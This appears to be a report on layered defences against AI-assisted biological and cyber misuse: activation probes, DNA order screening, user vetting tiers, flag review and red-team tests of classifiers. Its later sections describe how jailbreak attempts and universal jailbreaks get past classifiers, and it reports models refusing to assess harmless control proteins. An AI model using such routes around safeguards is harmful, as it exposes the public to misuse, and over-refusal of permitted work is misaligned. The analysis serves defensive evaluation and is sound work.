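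If the model's own refusals count as a layer, Karne's sensitivities imply that this layer's misses correlate more with those of the three activation classifiers (0.42 to 0.49) than with those of the four guard models (0.08 to 0.31). Karne's measurements of Gemma's activations suggest why. On a scale based on harmless prompts, the harm signal in the activations averaged 3.1 standard deviations for requests the model refused and 1.2 for those it answered. Latent Guard's threshold was 2.1, so it tended to miss the same requests that the model failed to refuse.

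A probe may therefore complement a guard model better than it complements the model's own refusals. The probe and the guard model both still depend on the conversation, so neither can detect a danger that leaves no trace in it. Screening DNA orders might detect such a danger.

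## Screening DNA orders outside the model

Someone who gets harmful biological advice from a chatbot still has to carry it out in a laboratory, and much of that work needs synthetic DNA. Most laboratories order it by sending the sequence to a supplier, which can check both the sequence and the buyer before making the DNA. Cyberattacks have no such checkpoint, because an attacker can run code as soon as a model has written it.

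IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a field guide from a US think tank, compares synthetic DNA with more than 200 other places where governments or companies could intervene, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and considers synthetic DNA the most promising. Almost every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic requires synthetic DNA, whereas restricting a specialised laboratory mouse would affect only a few pathogens. A DNA sequence also reveals far more about a buyer's purpose than an order for pipettes does. Only about 200 companies make gene-length DNA, about a third of them in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the EU.

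Some dangerous work doesn't involve DNA synthesis companies. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on new US screening rules, quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who points out that scientists can modify DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. Screening systems are also hard to test. IFP knows of no case in which anyone used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so researchers have no data from real attacks and have to measure sensitivity on substitutes, such as known toxins or staged orders.

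### An order's path

Suppose a university laboratory orders a gene from a toxin-producing bacterium to develop a vaccine. The supplier's software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, usually by alignment, which lines up two sequences and scores how closely they match. A close match with a hazard makes the gene a "sequence of concern". The supplier then investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA, as Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*.

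Responsible suppliers also check customers whose sequences raise no concern. They look at publications and institutional affiliations, and search sanctions lists. When an ordered sequence matches a sequence of concern, an expert has to judge whether the matching part is dangerous, since many genes in a harmful bacterium have routine functions and close counterparts in harmless relatives. The expert may clear the order, ask the laboratory for evidence of its project, or refuse the order. ASPR's *synthetic nucleic acid screening*, a guidance page from the US health department, also recommends that everyone involved keep records when a sequence of concern is transferred.

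This process is a cascade in which software screens orders first and people review the ones it flags. A false alarm from the software takes up review time and delays the order but doesn't by itself lead to a refusal. A supplier can therefore accept a higher false positive rate from its software than a chatbot company can from a classifier that blocks answers directly.

Review costs still limit how many flagged orders a supplier can afford to check. A study that IFP cites found that checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, and that the AI-assisted checks were at least as accurate. If 1% of 100,000 harmless orders triggered such a check, the checks would cost about $14,000 with human reviewers or $1,200 with AI assistance. Expert analysis of the sequences would add to either total.

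Comparing sequences is cheap, partly because free tools exist. One, the Common Mechanism from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), is open-source, so suppliers can run it on their own computers. Another, SecureDNA, encrypts each order before checking it to keep the customer's design private.

Published error rates for these two tools are hard to find, and commercial systems are even harder to assess. *CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) notes that the major suppliers and their industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, publish neither their screening procedures nor their reference lists. They have a security reason for keeping these private, but outsiders therefore can't calculate J for the systems that check real orders. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) cites a 2026 comparison of screening tools on a reference dataset from the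 US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Shared tests like this are the most promising way to get comparable figures without publishing the hazard lists.

### AI-redesigned proteins

Alignment detects similar sequences, but two proteins with quite different sequences can do the same job. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a Microsoft-led team (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues) used AI design tools to generate variants of hazardous natural proteins whose sequences had little in common with the originals. They then tested whether screening tools could recognise these variants.

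Some of the screening tools couldn't detect the variants reliably. Developers deployed patches during the project, and by the end the tools detected on average 97% of the variants that were more likely, based on computer measures, to work like the natural proteins.

That average could hide a weak tool. If three tools each detected 99% of the variants and a fourth detected 91%, the average would still be 97%, but a supplier using the fourth would miss nine times as many variants as a supplier using any of the others. The average also relies on computer predictions of which variants would work, so the detection rate for variants that would prove dangerous in a laboratory could be higher or lower. A patch could raise the detection rate simply by making a tool flag more sequences, including harmless ones, so a supplier deciding whether to install it also needs the patched tool's false positive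 rate.

The result also depends on the design tools and patches available at the time. Monrad and colleagues (2026) warn in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that the abilities of newer AI agents may make many current screening protocols inadequate without further patches. They work at Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that promotes DNA screening, and one of them, Tessa Alexanian, helped build the Common Mechanism and took part in the Microsoft-led study. Their warning is more credible because they have good reason to defend screening.

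### Testing unfamiliar toxins

Those patches helped tools recognise new versions of known hazards. Hasan ran a harder test, in which the screener had to catch toxins from a biological family missing from its reference list. The data were 200 toxins and 400 harmless proteins from UniProt, a public protein database. In each of ten rounds, Hasan set aside one family, such as pit vipers, scorpions or cone snails, and used the remaining proteins to build the screener and choose its threshold. Hasan chose the threshold using conformal risk control, which limits the expected miss rate on new items, and set that limit at 5%.

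Hasan first scored proteins on sequence similarity alone, based on how many stretches of five amino acids each protein shared with its closest match among the listed toxins. This screener caught every toxin but also flagged every harmless protein in all ten rounds, so its J was zero.

This can happen because of how the method sets its threshold. Each round had between 51 and 58 toxins for calibration. With 55, one miss is within the 5% limit, because (1 + 1)/(55 + 1) is 3.6%, but two misses exceed it at 5.4%. The threshold therefore can't be higher than the second-lowest toxin score. If two of the 55 toxins look no more like the listed toxins than ordinary proteins do, the threshold has to be so low that ordinary proteins get flagged too.

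The small reference list is a more likely cause of the failure than the missing family, which Hasan blames. That family's toxins weren't in the calibration set either, so their scores can't have lowered the threshold. In each round, the list held only about 120 to 137 of the roughly 6,000 toxins in the database, and some calibration toxins probably had no close relative on it. Hasan also chose a deliberately simple similarity measure to stand in for public alignment tools, not for any commercial system. The result shows the effect of combining a strict limit on misses with a weak score, and it doesn't suggest that suppliers' own tools flag everything.

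Hasan then added two signals based on a text description of each protein, which gives its name, source organism, keywords and function. For one signal, five language models from different companies read the description and rate the hazard from 0 to 1. The screener drops the highest and lowest ratings and averages the other three. For the other signal, an embedding model turns the description into a list of numbers, and the screener measures how close that list is to those of known toxins. The combined score has the same form as a linear probe's:

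S = σ(w₁·similarity + w₂·panel + w₃·embedding + b)

None of the weights can be negative, so stronger evidence of hazard from one signal never lowers the score.

| Signals used | Mean miss rate | Mean false positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence similarity | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Description embedding | 0.45% | 6.85% | 0.927 |
| Language-model panel | 0% | 1.75% | 0.983 |
| Panel and embedding | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |
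| All three | 0% | 0.5% | 0.995 |

With all three signals, the screener detected all 138 toxins across the ten rounds. Its only false alarm was for one of the 20 harmless proteins in the sea anemone round. Without the sequence similarity signal, it made no errors.

The best version of this DNA screener therefore relies entirely on a curated database entry and doesn't use the sequence. A real order, as Hasan describes it, consists of a sequence and information about the customer. The test may also have given away the answers, because Hasan counted a protein as hazardous if UniProt had given it the keyword "Toxin", and the descriptions included UniProt's keywords. Hasan's explanation of the method doesn't mention removing this keyword. Even without it, the name and function of a venom protein would usually reveal what it is. Hasan doesn't test descriptions that a customer has written to mislead.

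The measured error rates of zero are also uncertain. The wolf spider round had only five toxins, and catching all five is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 45%. All ten families are venomous animals, so the test provides little evidence about how well screening works for viruses or bacteria.

### What the guarantee allows

Conformal risk control assumes that new items come from the same source as the calibration items, and Hasan broke that assumption on purpose by setting aside whole families. The guarantee therefore needs an extra term:

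expected miss rate ≤ α + TV

Here α is the 5% limit, and TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of calibration scores and test scores, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Hasan's estimates of TV range from 0.19 for pit vipers to 0.44 for wolf spiders, so the upper bound on the expected miss rate ranges from 24% to 49%. A supplier relying only on the guarantee would have to accept that the screener might miss almost half the toxins in an unfamiliar family.

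Even these ceilings aren't strict, because Hasan describes the TV estimate as a coarse approximation that could be too low. Calculating it also requires scores from the unfamiliar family, which a supplier wouldn't have for a hazard nobody had seen before.

Hasan concludes that the main obstacle to better guarantees is a shortage of calibration data. The shortage does limit α, which can't go below about 1.8% with 55 toxins. Reaching 0.1% would take at least 999, and UniProt has enough. But more toxins from familiar families wouldn't make an unfamiliar family resemble them. With α at 0.1% and the same TV, the ceiling would still be about 19% for pit vipers and 44% for wolf spiders.

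### Language models and a sequence gate

Hasan's language models did well when given a written description. Ali and colleagues gave language models the amino-acid sequence instead, and compared them with a "sequence gate", a classifier built on ESM-2, which is a model trained on protein sequences. The 844 test proteins included 482 toxins, which served as safe proxies for real agents of concern, and 362 harmless controls. None was closely related to the proteins used to train the gate.

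Three Claude models were asked to assess every protein. Claude Haiku 4.5 allowed all 482 toxin proxies, often describing them as defensins, immune proteins with a similar fold. Ali and colleagues consider that a reasonable guess about the structure but a poor reason to call the protein safe. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to assess 399 toxin proxies and 136 controls, and Claude Opus 4.8 declined to assess 368 toxin proxies and 24 controls.

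The results depend heavily on how those refusals count. The table gives both versions, along with the sequence gate at two thresholds.

| System | Treatment of refusals | Sensitivity | False positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Same either way | 0% | 0.3% | −0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Left out | 2.4% | 0% | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Counted as flags | 83.2% | 37.6% | 0.46 |
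| Claude Opus 4.8 | Left out | 28.1% | 1.5% | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Counted as flags | 83.0% | 8.0% | 0.75 |
| Sequence gate, strict threshold | – | 72.0% | 1.1% | 0.71 |
| Sequence gate, looser threshold | – | 98.8% | 8.0% | 0.91 |

If refusals count as flags, Opus has a higher J than the gate has at the gate's strict threshold. But at the same false positive rate as Opus, the gate catches 98.8% of the toxin proxies, compared with 83.0% for Opus.

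Ali and colleagues argue that a refusal is a policy response that happens to be more common for hazardous proteins, and doesn't show that the model has identified a hazard. A supplier may care less about why a model refuses than about which orders it refuses. Opus declined toxin proxies 11.5 times as often as controls, so its refusals would help a supplier decide which orders an expert should see. Sonnet's would be much less useful, because they would send more than a third of harmless orders to review.

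The researchers also tested five language models, including models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, on 200 of the proteins, and none performed nearly as well as the gate. If missing answers count as "allow", DeepSeek's model flagged 54% of the toxin proxies and 12% of the controls. At the same 12% false positive rate, the gate flagged every toxin proxy. An earlier test had measured DeepSeek's sensitivity as zero, so a supplier that used such a model would have to test it again after every update.

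The gate's 72% sensitivity is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 43% to 89%, and only four controls scored above its strict threshold. A classifier that used only amino acid proportions caught 56.2% at the same false positive rate, so much of the gate's success may come from the kind of shortcut that Quan and colleagues found in ToxinPred2. The software that Ali and colleagues released doesn't include this gate and uses a simpler method.

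A standard similarity search caught only 20.7% of the toxin proxies at the strict threshold. It would do much better on orders for familiar toxins, since Ali and colleagues chose test proteins that didn't closely resemble the reference proteins. For the same reason, this figure doesn't contradict the 97% that Wittmann and colleagues reported for patched tools, which screened for redesigned versions of known proteins.

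### What each checkpoint can detect

A chat classifier has access to the user's stated purpose and the instructions the model is about to give, but not to any DNA order the user places. The supplier that receives the order knows the sequence and who is buying it, but hasn't seen the conversation that led to it.

A student who asks a chatbot why an experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing may already have all the materials. In that case there is no DNA order to screen, so only the chat safeguards can stop the answer. If someone instead designs a toxin with specialist software on a private computer, no chat classifier runs, and the DNA supplier may be the first to examine the design. The supplier is also better placed than a chat classifier to avoid wrongly refusing a vaccine researcher whose questions sound alarming, because it can confirm the researcher's employer and ask about the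 project.

Order screening adds protection only for misuse that needs an order, from a supplier that screens. Suppose the chat safeguards miss 20% of misuse attempts, half of those missed attempts require a DNA order, and 60% of the orders go to suppliers that screen. If screening catches 80% of the orders it examines, it stops

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 24%

of the attempts that the chat safeguards missed. The combined miss rate falls from 20% to 15.2%. If every attempt needed an order and every supplier screened, it would fall to 4%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a checkpoint with 80% sensitivity can contribute far less than its own error rates suggest.

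The two checkpoints examine different information, so their misses should be less correlated than those of two text classifiers. They could still share a weakness, because a person with a genuine job at a respected laboratory may pass a supplier's customer check and also qualify for vetted access to an AI model. To measure how often both fail, researchers would need to follow the same staged attempts from the chat to the order.

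BioFirewall adds a check between a conversation with the model and a DNA order. It examines structured plans for editing human genomes, including where the new DNA would go, whether the change would be heritable, and how large it would be. A harmless sequence can cause leukaemia if it is inserted next to the wrong gene, as happened in early gene-therapy trials, and a supplier can't detect that risk from the sequence alone. Ali and colleagues say their system doesn't replace model refusals or order screening.

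Ali and colleagues have little evidence on BioFirewall's false positives. It refused none of 288 legitimate plans, which would put its true refusal rate for such plans below about 1% if the plans were independent. But the plans came from only three templates, and 280 were copies of one template with a different gene name in each. If only the three templates count as independent cases, the upper limit rises to 63%. The paper reports both limits.

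### Screening duties in late 2026

Error rates matter only for orders that someone screens, and in most places the law still doesn't require screening. The United States issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on November 5, 2026. It requires researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, certified suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of a DNA sequence) with a NIST-verified tool. They must also check who their customers are, report flagged orders to the authorities, and keep records for at least eight years.

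The policy replaces a 2024 framework under which suppliers screened each 200-nucleotide stretch of an order, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. A shorter minimum length brings more orders under screening but may increase false alarms, because a short stretch gives the software less information to tell a dangerous gene from a harmless related one.

From October 13, 2026, the old framework would also have required suppliers to look for sequences with dangerous functions, even if they don't resemble a listed hazard. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, wrote on October 2 that the government still hadn't issued the promised guidance. The low detection rates for similarity search in Ali and colleagues' test help explain why such a standard is attractive, but the wide uncertainty around their gate shows why it would be hard to enforce. Under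 the new policy, NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. It will also test screening tools and suppliers with staged orders.

Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against the whole institution. But the duties phase in over 340 days and take full effect only in October 2027, so much of this system isn't yet operating in late 2026. NIST's work also depends on available funding. Drew Endy of Stanford University, quoted by 王, says NIST has a great deal to do in a short time and may not get the money.

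Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, need separate rules because no supplier handles the finished sequence. The policy requires certified manufacturers' machines to refuse any job that a verified screening tool hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under NIST-verified conditions. Gronvall points out that this applies only to new machines. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs for machines already in laboratories.

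Europe has gone less far. IFP wrote in June 2026 that governments had yet to implement screening mandates, though the EU had included screening in its proposed Biotech Act and the UK had named mandatory screening as a priority in its 2025 biological security strategy. IFP cites an estimate that mandatory screening in the UK would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, with a net benefit of £150 million a year, which implies costs of about £60 million a year. Any such estimate depends heavily on the probability of an engineered pandemic, which is unknown.

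| | Screening duty | Outside the duty |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Buyers with federal life-science funding must use certified suppliers; duties phase in until October 2027 | Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals; suppliers that serve only them; benchtop machines already in use |
| EU | None in force as of June 2026; proposed in the Biotech Act | All suppliers and machines, unless their makers screen voluntarily |
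| UK | None in force as of June 2026; a stated government priority | All suppliers and machines, unless their makers screen voluntarily |

US rules can affect suppliers abroad. IFP spoke to a German company that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to stay eligible for US research grants. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that the economic incentive of access to the US market may spread screening without an international agreement.

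Only legislation would impose a duty on private buyers in the United States. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to require gene suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). A separate bill is before the House, and California's Assembly Bill 1864 proposes similar state rules. In November, NTI was still urging Congress to combine the federal bills and extend them to every supplier, reseller and benchtop manufacturer selling to US or foreign customers.

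Gammack describes the industry consortium's voluntary rules as largely an "honor system" in which a company that skips screening may win the order. IFP reports that a 2025 study found that many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. Critics disputed the study's methods, but IFP says several unpublished studies support the overall finding.

The benefit of wider coverage depends on what misusers know. IFP modelled a buyer who might give up, get caught or try again, and found that screening by a small share of suppliers achieves almost nothing. The benefit grows rapidly once coverage passes 50–60%, and IFP wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030. It compares the deterrent effect with that of LoJack, a hidden tracking device that sharply reduced car theft in American cities although fewer than 2% of cars had one. This comparison makes DNA screening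 look too effective, since such low coverage brings almost no benefit in IFP's own model.

In setting its target, IFP also assumes that buyers can't easily tell which suppliers screen, so it opposes public lists of those that do. The new US policy makes it harder to keep this information from buyers, because researchers who may buy only from certified suppliers need a way to identify them.

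## Vetting users and reviewing flagged requests

DNA suppliers check who is ordering as well as what they order. AI developers can similarly ask users to prove who they are and loosen the safeguards for those they approve. A detailed question about how a virus enters human cells is less worrying from a virologist whose employer the developer has confirmed than from an anonymous account.

### One classifier, two thresholds

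The best threshold for blocking a request rises with k = (1 − P)·B / (P·M), where P is the base rate of misuse, B is the cost of a false block, and M is the cost of a missed misuse. Vetting should lower P, because most misusers won't apply or won't pass. It should also raise B, because a false block may delay a vaccine project instead of a homework assignment. Both changes raise k, so the classifier should use a higher threshold for vetted researchers and block fewer of their requests.

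The example below applies one classifier to two groups, using assumed numbers throughout. The scores follow the same two bell curves as in the earlier threshold example. Harm is measured in units of one false block of an ordinary user.

| | General public | Vetted researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests per million | 100 | 10 |
| Cost of a false block | 1 | 5 |
| Cost of a miss | 1,000 | 1,000 |
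| k | 10 | 500 |
| Best threshold, in standard deviations above the harmless average | 2.27 | 3.57 |
| Sensitivity at that threshold | 76.8% | 28.4% |
| False positive rate at that threshold | 1.17% | 0.018% |
| Loss per million requests at the public's threshold | 34,900 | 60,700 |
| Loss per million requests at the researchers' threshold | 71,800 | 8,000 |
| Loss per million requests with no classifier | 100,000 | 10,000 |

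With the threshold used for the public, the classifier would catch about 8 of the researchers' 10 harmful requests but block 11,700 harmless ones, and the loss would be six times as large as with no classifier. With the researchers' own threshold, it would catch about 3 of the 10 but block fewer than 200 harmless requests. A shared threshold would probably be even worse for real researchers, because a virologist's ordinary questions look more like dangerous ones than most people's do.

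The weakest assumption is that a miss does equal harm in both groups. A trained virologist could do more with a dangerous answer than most people, and US investigators concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001. If a miss among researchers were 50 times as harmful as one among the public, k would be 10 for both groups, and vetting would not justify a different threshold.

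Vetting also has to be good enough to lower P, because looser safeguards attract misusers. Suppose 1 in 10,000 members of the public is a misuser, compared with 1 in 1,000 applicants, and 80% of honest applicants pass vetting. If 1% of misusers also pass, about 1 in 80,000 approved users is a misuser. If 20% of misusers pass, the figure is about 1 in 4,000, which is a higher proportion than among the public.

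### What developers check and unlock

Developers check users outside the chat because anyone can type that they are a researcher. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than its Opus 5 model does.

According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September 2026, Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards. Anyone with a paid plan can use Fable, but its classifiers pass many biology and cybersecurity requests to a weaker Opus model. Mythos is restricted to vetted users, who get the stronger model's answers in their own field.

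The fallback to Opus makes a false block less disruptive, since the user still gets an answer, but it can still annoy customers enough that they leave. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic's 85% cut in biology fallbacks applies to benign questions about elementary biology and medicine. Requests about life-science research and development still go to Opus, so professional biologists need vetting to use the stronger model for this work.

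Vetting mostly changes how dual-use requests are treated. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, a help page from July 2026, separates these from prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which have little or no legitimate purpose and which users can't apply to unlock. Knowing who the user is matters less for prohibited uses, because even an honest security team rarely needs them.

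The cybersecurity schemes are the most detailed. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as of early December 2026 and the help page for Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent programme, as of the end of November.

| Tier | What the developer checks | What approval unlocks | What stays restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Identity or business registration, security work, login security | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Penetration testing and exploit development |
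| Anthropic, Red Team Access (organisations, up to 75 users) | Also evidence of past testing, such as certifications or reports, and stricter security, including background checks on staff | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Testing critical infrastructure |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access (organisations, up to 25 users) | In-depth review with the US government | Authorised testing of systems such as power grids | Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage, as in every tier |
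| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Identity, intended use, risk | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some older models | GPT-6.2 models keep standard safeguards |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red (organisations) | The same, for an organisation | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 models, and access to a specialised cyber model | Work on systems the user has no permission to test |

OpenAI's rule that newer models need a higher tier fits the formula for k. A more capable model makes a miss more harmful, so M is larger and the threshold should be lower unless the user has passed stricter checks.

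Approval loosens the safeguards on only some of an organisation's work. In OpenAI's coding app, Codex, Daybreak is off until a user switches it on. Administrators of Anthropic's business accounts assign access to particular roles or workspaces. Both companies also require separate arrangements before a customer can use the looser safeguards in services for its own clients.

OpenAI has several access routes for biology. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks an organisation to prove its identity and show that the planned research fits its mission. The organisation must also have a way to report misconduct, controls on insiders, and a named person who oversees access. A separate scheme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, lets selected institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, while the system still blocks help with weapons. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind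 for life sciences research* (2026) describes a specialised model for approved organisations, and *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* covers vetted developers and governments working on defences against biological threats.

Anthropic changed its plans for biologists during 2026. When it launched Fable 5 in June, it said it would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards, but not the cyber safeguards, for a small number of approved researchers. By September, its Life Sciences Verification Program instead offered Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research, which is closer to the example's higher threshold than to having no classifier. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants with the US government and planned to open the programme to more scientists.

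### From a flag to a decision about an account

A developer can also let a flagged request through, log it, and have a model or a person review it later. Logging doesn't interrupt the user, so the developer can log requests that score well below the blocking threshold. Outright refusals may also lead malicious users to vary their approach, which makes misuse harder to see, according to *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers.

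Reviewing conversations later requires storing them. Since June 2026, Anthropic has by default kept all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to find attacks that span many requests. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that monitoring on all its models helps the company decide when to act against an account. OpenAI also reviews accounts with enough flags.

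Precision determines how much of the reviewers' time goes to real misuse. In the earlier example of a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, the classifier with a 0.05% false positive rate raised about 590 flags, of which 90 were genuine. If each flag takes ten minutes to review, and the million exchanges are one day's traffic, the company needs about 12 full-time reviewers. With the classifier that has a 1% false positive rate, it would need about 210 to find the same 90 harmful exchanges.

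Precision is lower among vetted users because so few of them misuse the model. With 10 harmful requests per million instead of 100, the classifier with the 0.05% false-positive rate would flag about 56 honest requests for each harmful one. A reviewer who sees mostly false alarms all day may start to clear flags without reading them properly. A model that screens the flags first can help. If it dismissed 90% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the genuine flags, people would read about six honest requests for each harmful one.

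Counting flags per account makes a weak classifier more useful against someone who needs repeated help. At the researchers' threshold in the first example, the classifier misses 72% of harmful requests. But if its errors were independent, someone who sent 20 harmful requests would have a 99% chance of triggering at least two flags. An honest researcher who sent 1,500 requests in a month would have about a 3% chance of doing so.

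Even so, most accounts with two flags would belong to honest people. If every misuser sends 20 harmful requests among 1,500, the example's base rate means that about one account in 1,300 belongs to a misuser. About 40 honest researchers would then have two flags for each misuser who does, so two flags justify reviewing an account but not banning it. Real flags also cluster. A scientist who works on one dangerous bacterium may trigger the classifier every day, and a misuser whose wording gets past it once may keep getting through.

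Delayed review can stop later requests, but the misuser keeps any answers already given. Suppose the misuser sends two harmful requests a week. The second flag comes after about seven requests on average, and if reviewers take another week to close the account, the misuser will have sent about nine of the 20. If the misuser sent all 20 in one afternoon, the review would come too late to stop any of them. A developer therefore still has to block any answer that could do serious harm by itself.

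Reviewers also have to judge intent from text, and reading a full conversation doesn't always show whether its author was dangerous. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had found cases where people could have used its systems towards developing biological weapons, and Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that the claim met some scepticism.

### Privacy, unequal access and stolen accounts

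A company may not want an AI developer's staff to read its unpublished research, and individuals may object to handing over identity documents. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that, depending on the verification method, Anthropic can store a scan of an official ID, a photo or video, and measurements of the user's face.

Anthropic replies that it logs all human access to the retained conversations, deletes them after 30 days in almost all cases and doesn't train models on them. It is also introducing a system in which business customers keep the data in their own cloud storage and, by default, do any human review themselves. This protects trade secrets well but relies on a company to police its own staff, so it could expose one dishonest employee but would do much less against a firm whose managers were involved. Until the system is ready, eligible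 customers can use the models with no data retention, so Anthropic has no stored conversations to review.

Helton defends identity checks in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* by comparing them with the rules that require banks to verify their customers. The comparison explains why a developer would want to know the real name of anyone who can use its model to write exploits. But the law sets banks' duties, whereas Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. Applicants rejected from its cyber programme can reapply after seven days.

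Unequal access may be the harder objection. Individuals can apply only for the lowest cyber tier at either company, and OpenAI's trusted access for biology is for organisations. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a separate plan for academic laboratories, but only at US universities. An independent virologist who can't get vetted is held to the threshold for the public, where the classifier in the example would block about 66 times as many of her harmless requests as it would at the threshold for vetted users. Developers reply that they can't confirm as much about a person working alone. Anthropic does let small testing firms without the usual accreditations qualify for Red Team Access if they have at least two certified testers, a year's business registration and evidence of recent work.

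Researchers outside the US can also find it harder to get access. At launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain US organisations, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to include international partners. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed an applicant's legal environment as a possible reason for refusal, including the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access. That is a real security concern, but an honest scientist can't do anything about it. OpenAI has opened its specialised biology model more widely, and eligible organisations anywhere in the world have been able to request access since September 2026.

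Without identity checks, however, foreign users may lose access altogether. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Techzine reports that Anthropic could not immediately tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to the technology site tbreak, Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1.

Vetting the right person doesn't help if someone else uses the account. The Frontier Model Forum warns that misusers can pass identity checks with stolen identities, and that background checks may not predict what an employee will do later. OpenAI requires organisations in its biology programme to report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. Anthropic limits the number of users in its higher cyber tiers. From December 15, 2026, it requires users in even its lowest cyber tier to use phishing-resistant logins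 and stop using long-lived access keys. Until then, keys in that tier expire within seven days, so a stolen key alone gives access for at most a week. These rules do little to stop an approved researcher from misusing their own account, so both companies keep monitoring people they have vetted.

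## From measured error rates to a decision to deploy

Before releasing a model, a developer has to judge whether refusals, classifiers, user vetting and outside checks together keep the risk of misuse acceptably low. Benchmark error rates are part of the evidence, but they are measured on prompts written in advance, so they don't measure what happens when a misuser is blocked and tries something else.

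### Why a fixed test overstates protection

Sensitivity on a fixed test set is an average over its prompts, but a misuser needs only one method that works. Suppose a classifier stops 95% of jailbreak methods, and someone tries 20 methods with independent chances of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Someone who finds a working method can keep using it, which brings the classifier's sensitivity against that person close to zero.

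Anthropic reports that its first Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, so they stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Participants in a bounty programme still found one universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many harmful questions.

Recorded attacks from real people also don't show how attackers would adapt to the classifier being tested. Anthropic tested its probe on old red-team exchanges and, as is good practice, used only those from people whose attacks had never gone into classifier training. But those people had no chance to see what the probe blocked and change their approach.

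Red-teamers do get that chance, and they attack the whole service instead of the classifier alone. During development, Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs could let harmful requests through even when the classifier worked, and a benchmark run on the classifier alone would miss such bugs.

### The Constitutional Classifiers++ exercise

Cunningham and colleagues red-teamed their final system much as they had the earlier ones, again with eight weapons questions. Language models graded each answer against a checklist based on an unguarded model's answers, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as high as that model's. Participants earned more for methods that answered more questions, with a bonus for especially detailed answers. The top reward was $35,000. Participants could practise on four retired questions and their checklists.

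Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, a method that gets passing answers to more than five of the eight questions, after about 30 hours of work. Nobody found a method that got passing answers to all eight.

The successful method must therefore have answered six or seven questions. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions, and this method arguably qualifies. The claim that nobody found one relies on the stricter standard of answering all eight.

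The table compares the exercise with the earlier ones. The intervals assume that discoveries were independent.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 attempts (95% interval) | Methods that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 (0.010–0.032) | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 (0.001–0.032) | 1 |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 (0.003–0.021) | 0 |
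| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 (0.0001–0.028) | 0 |

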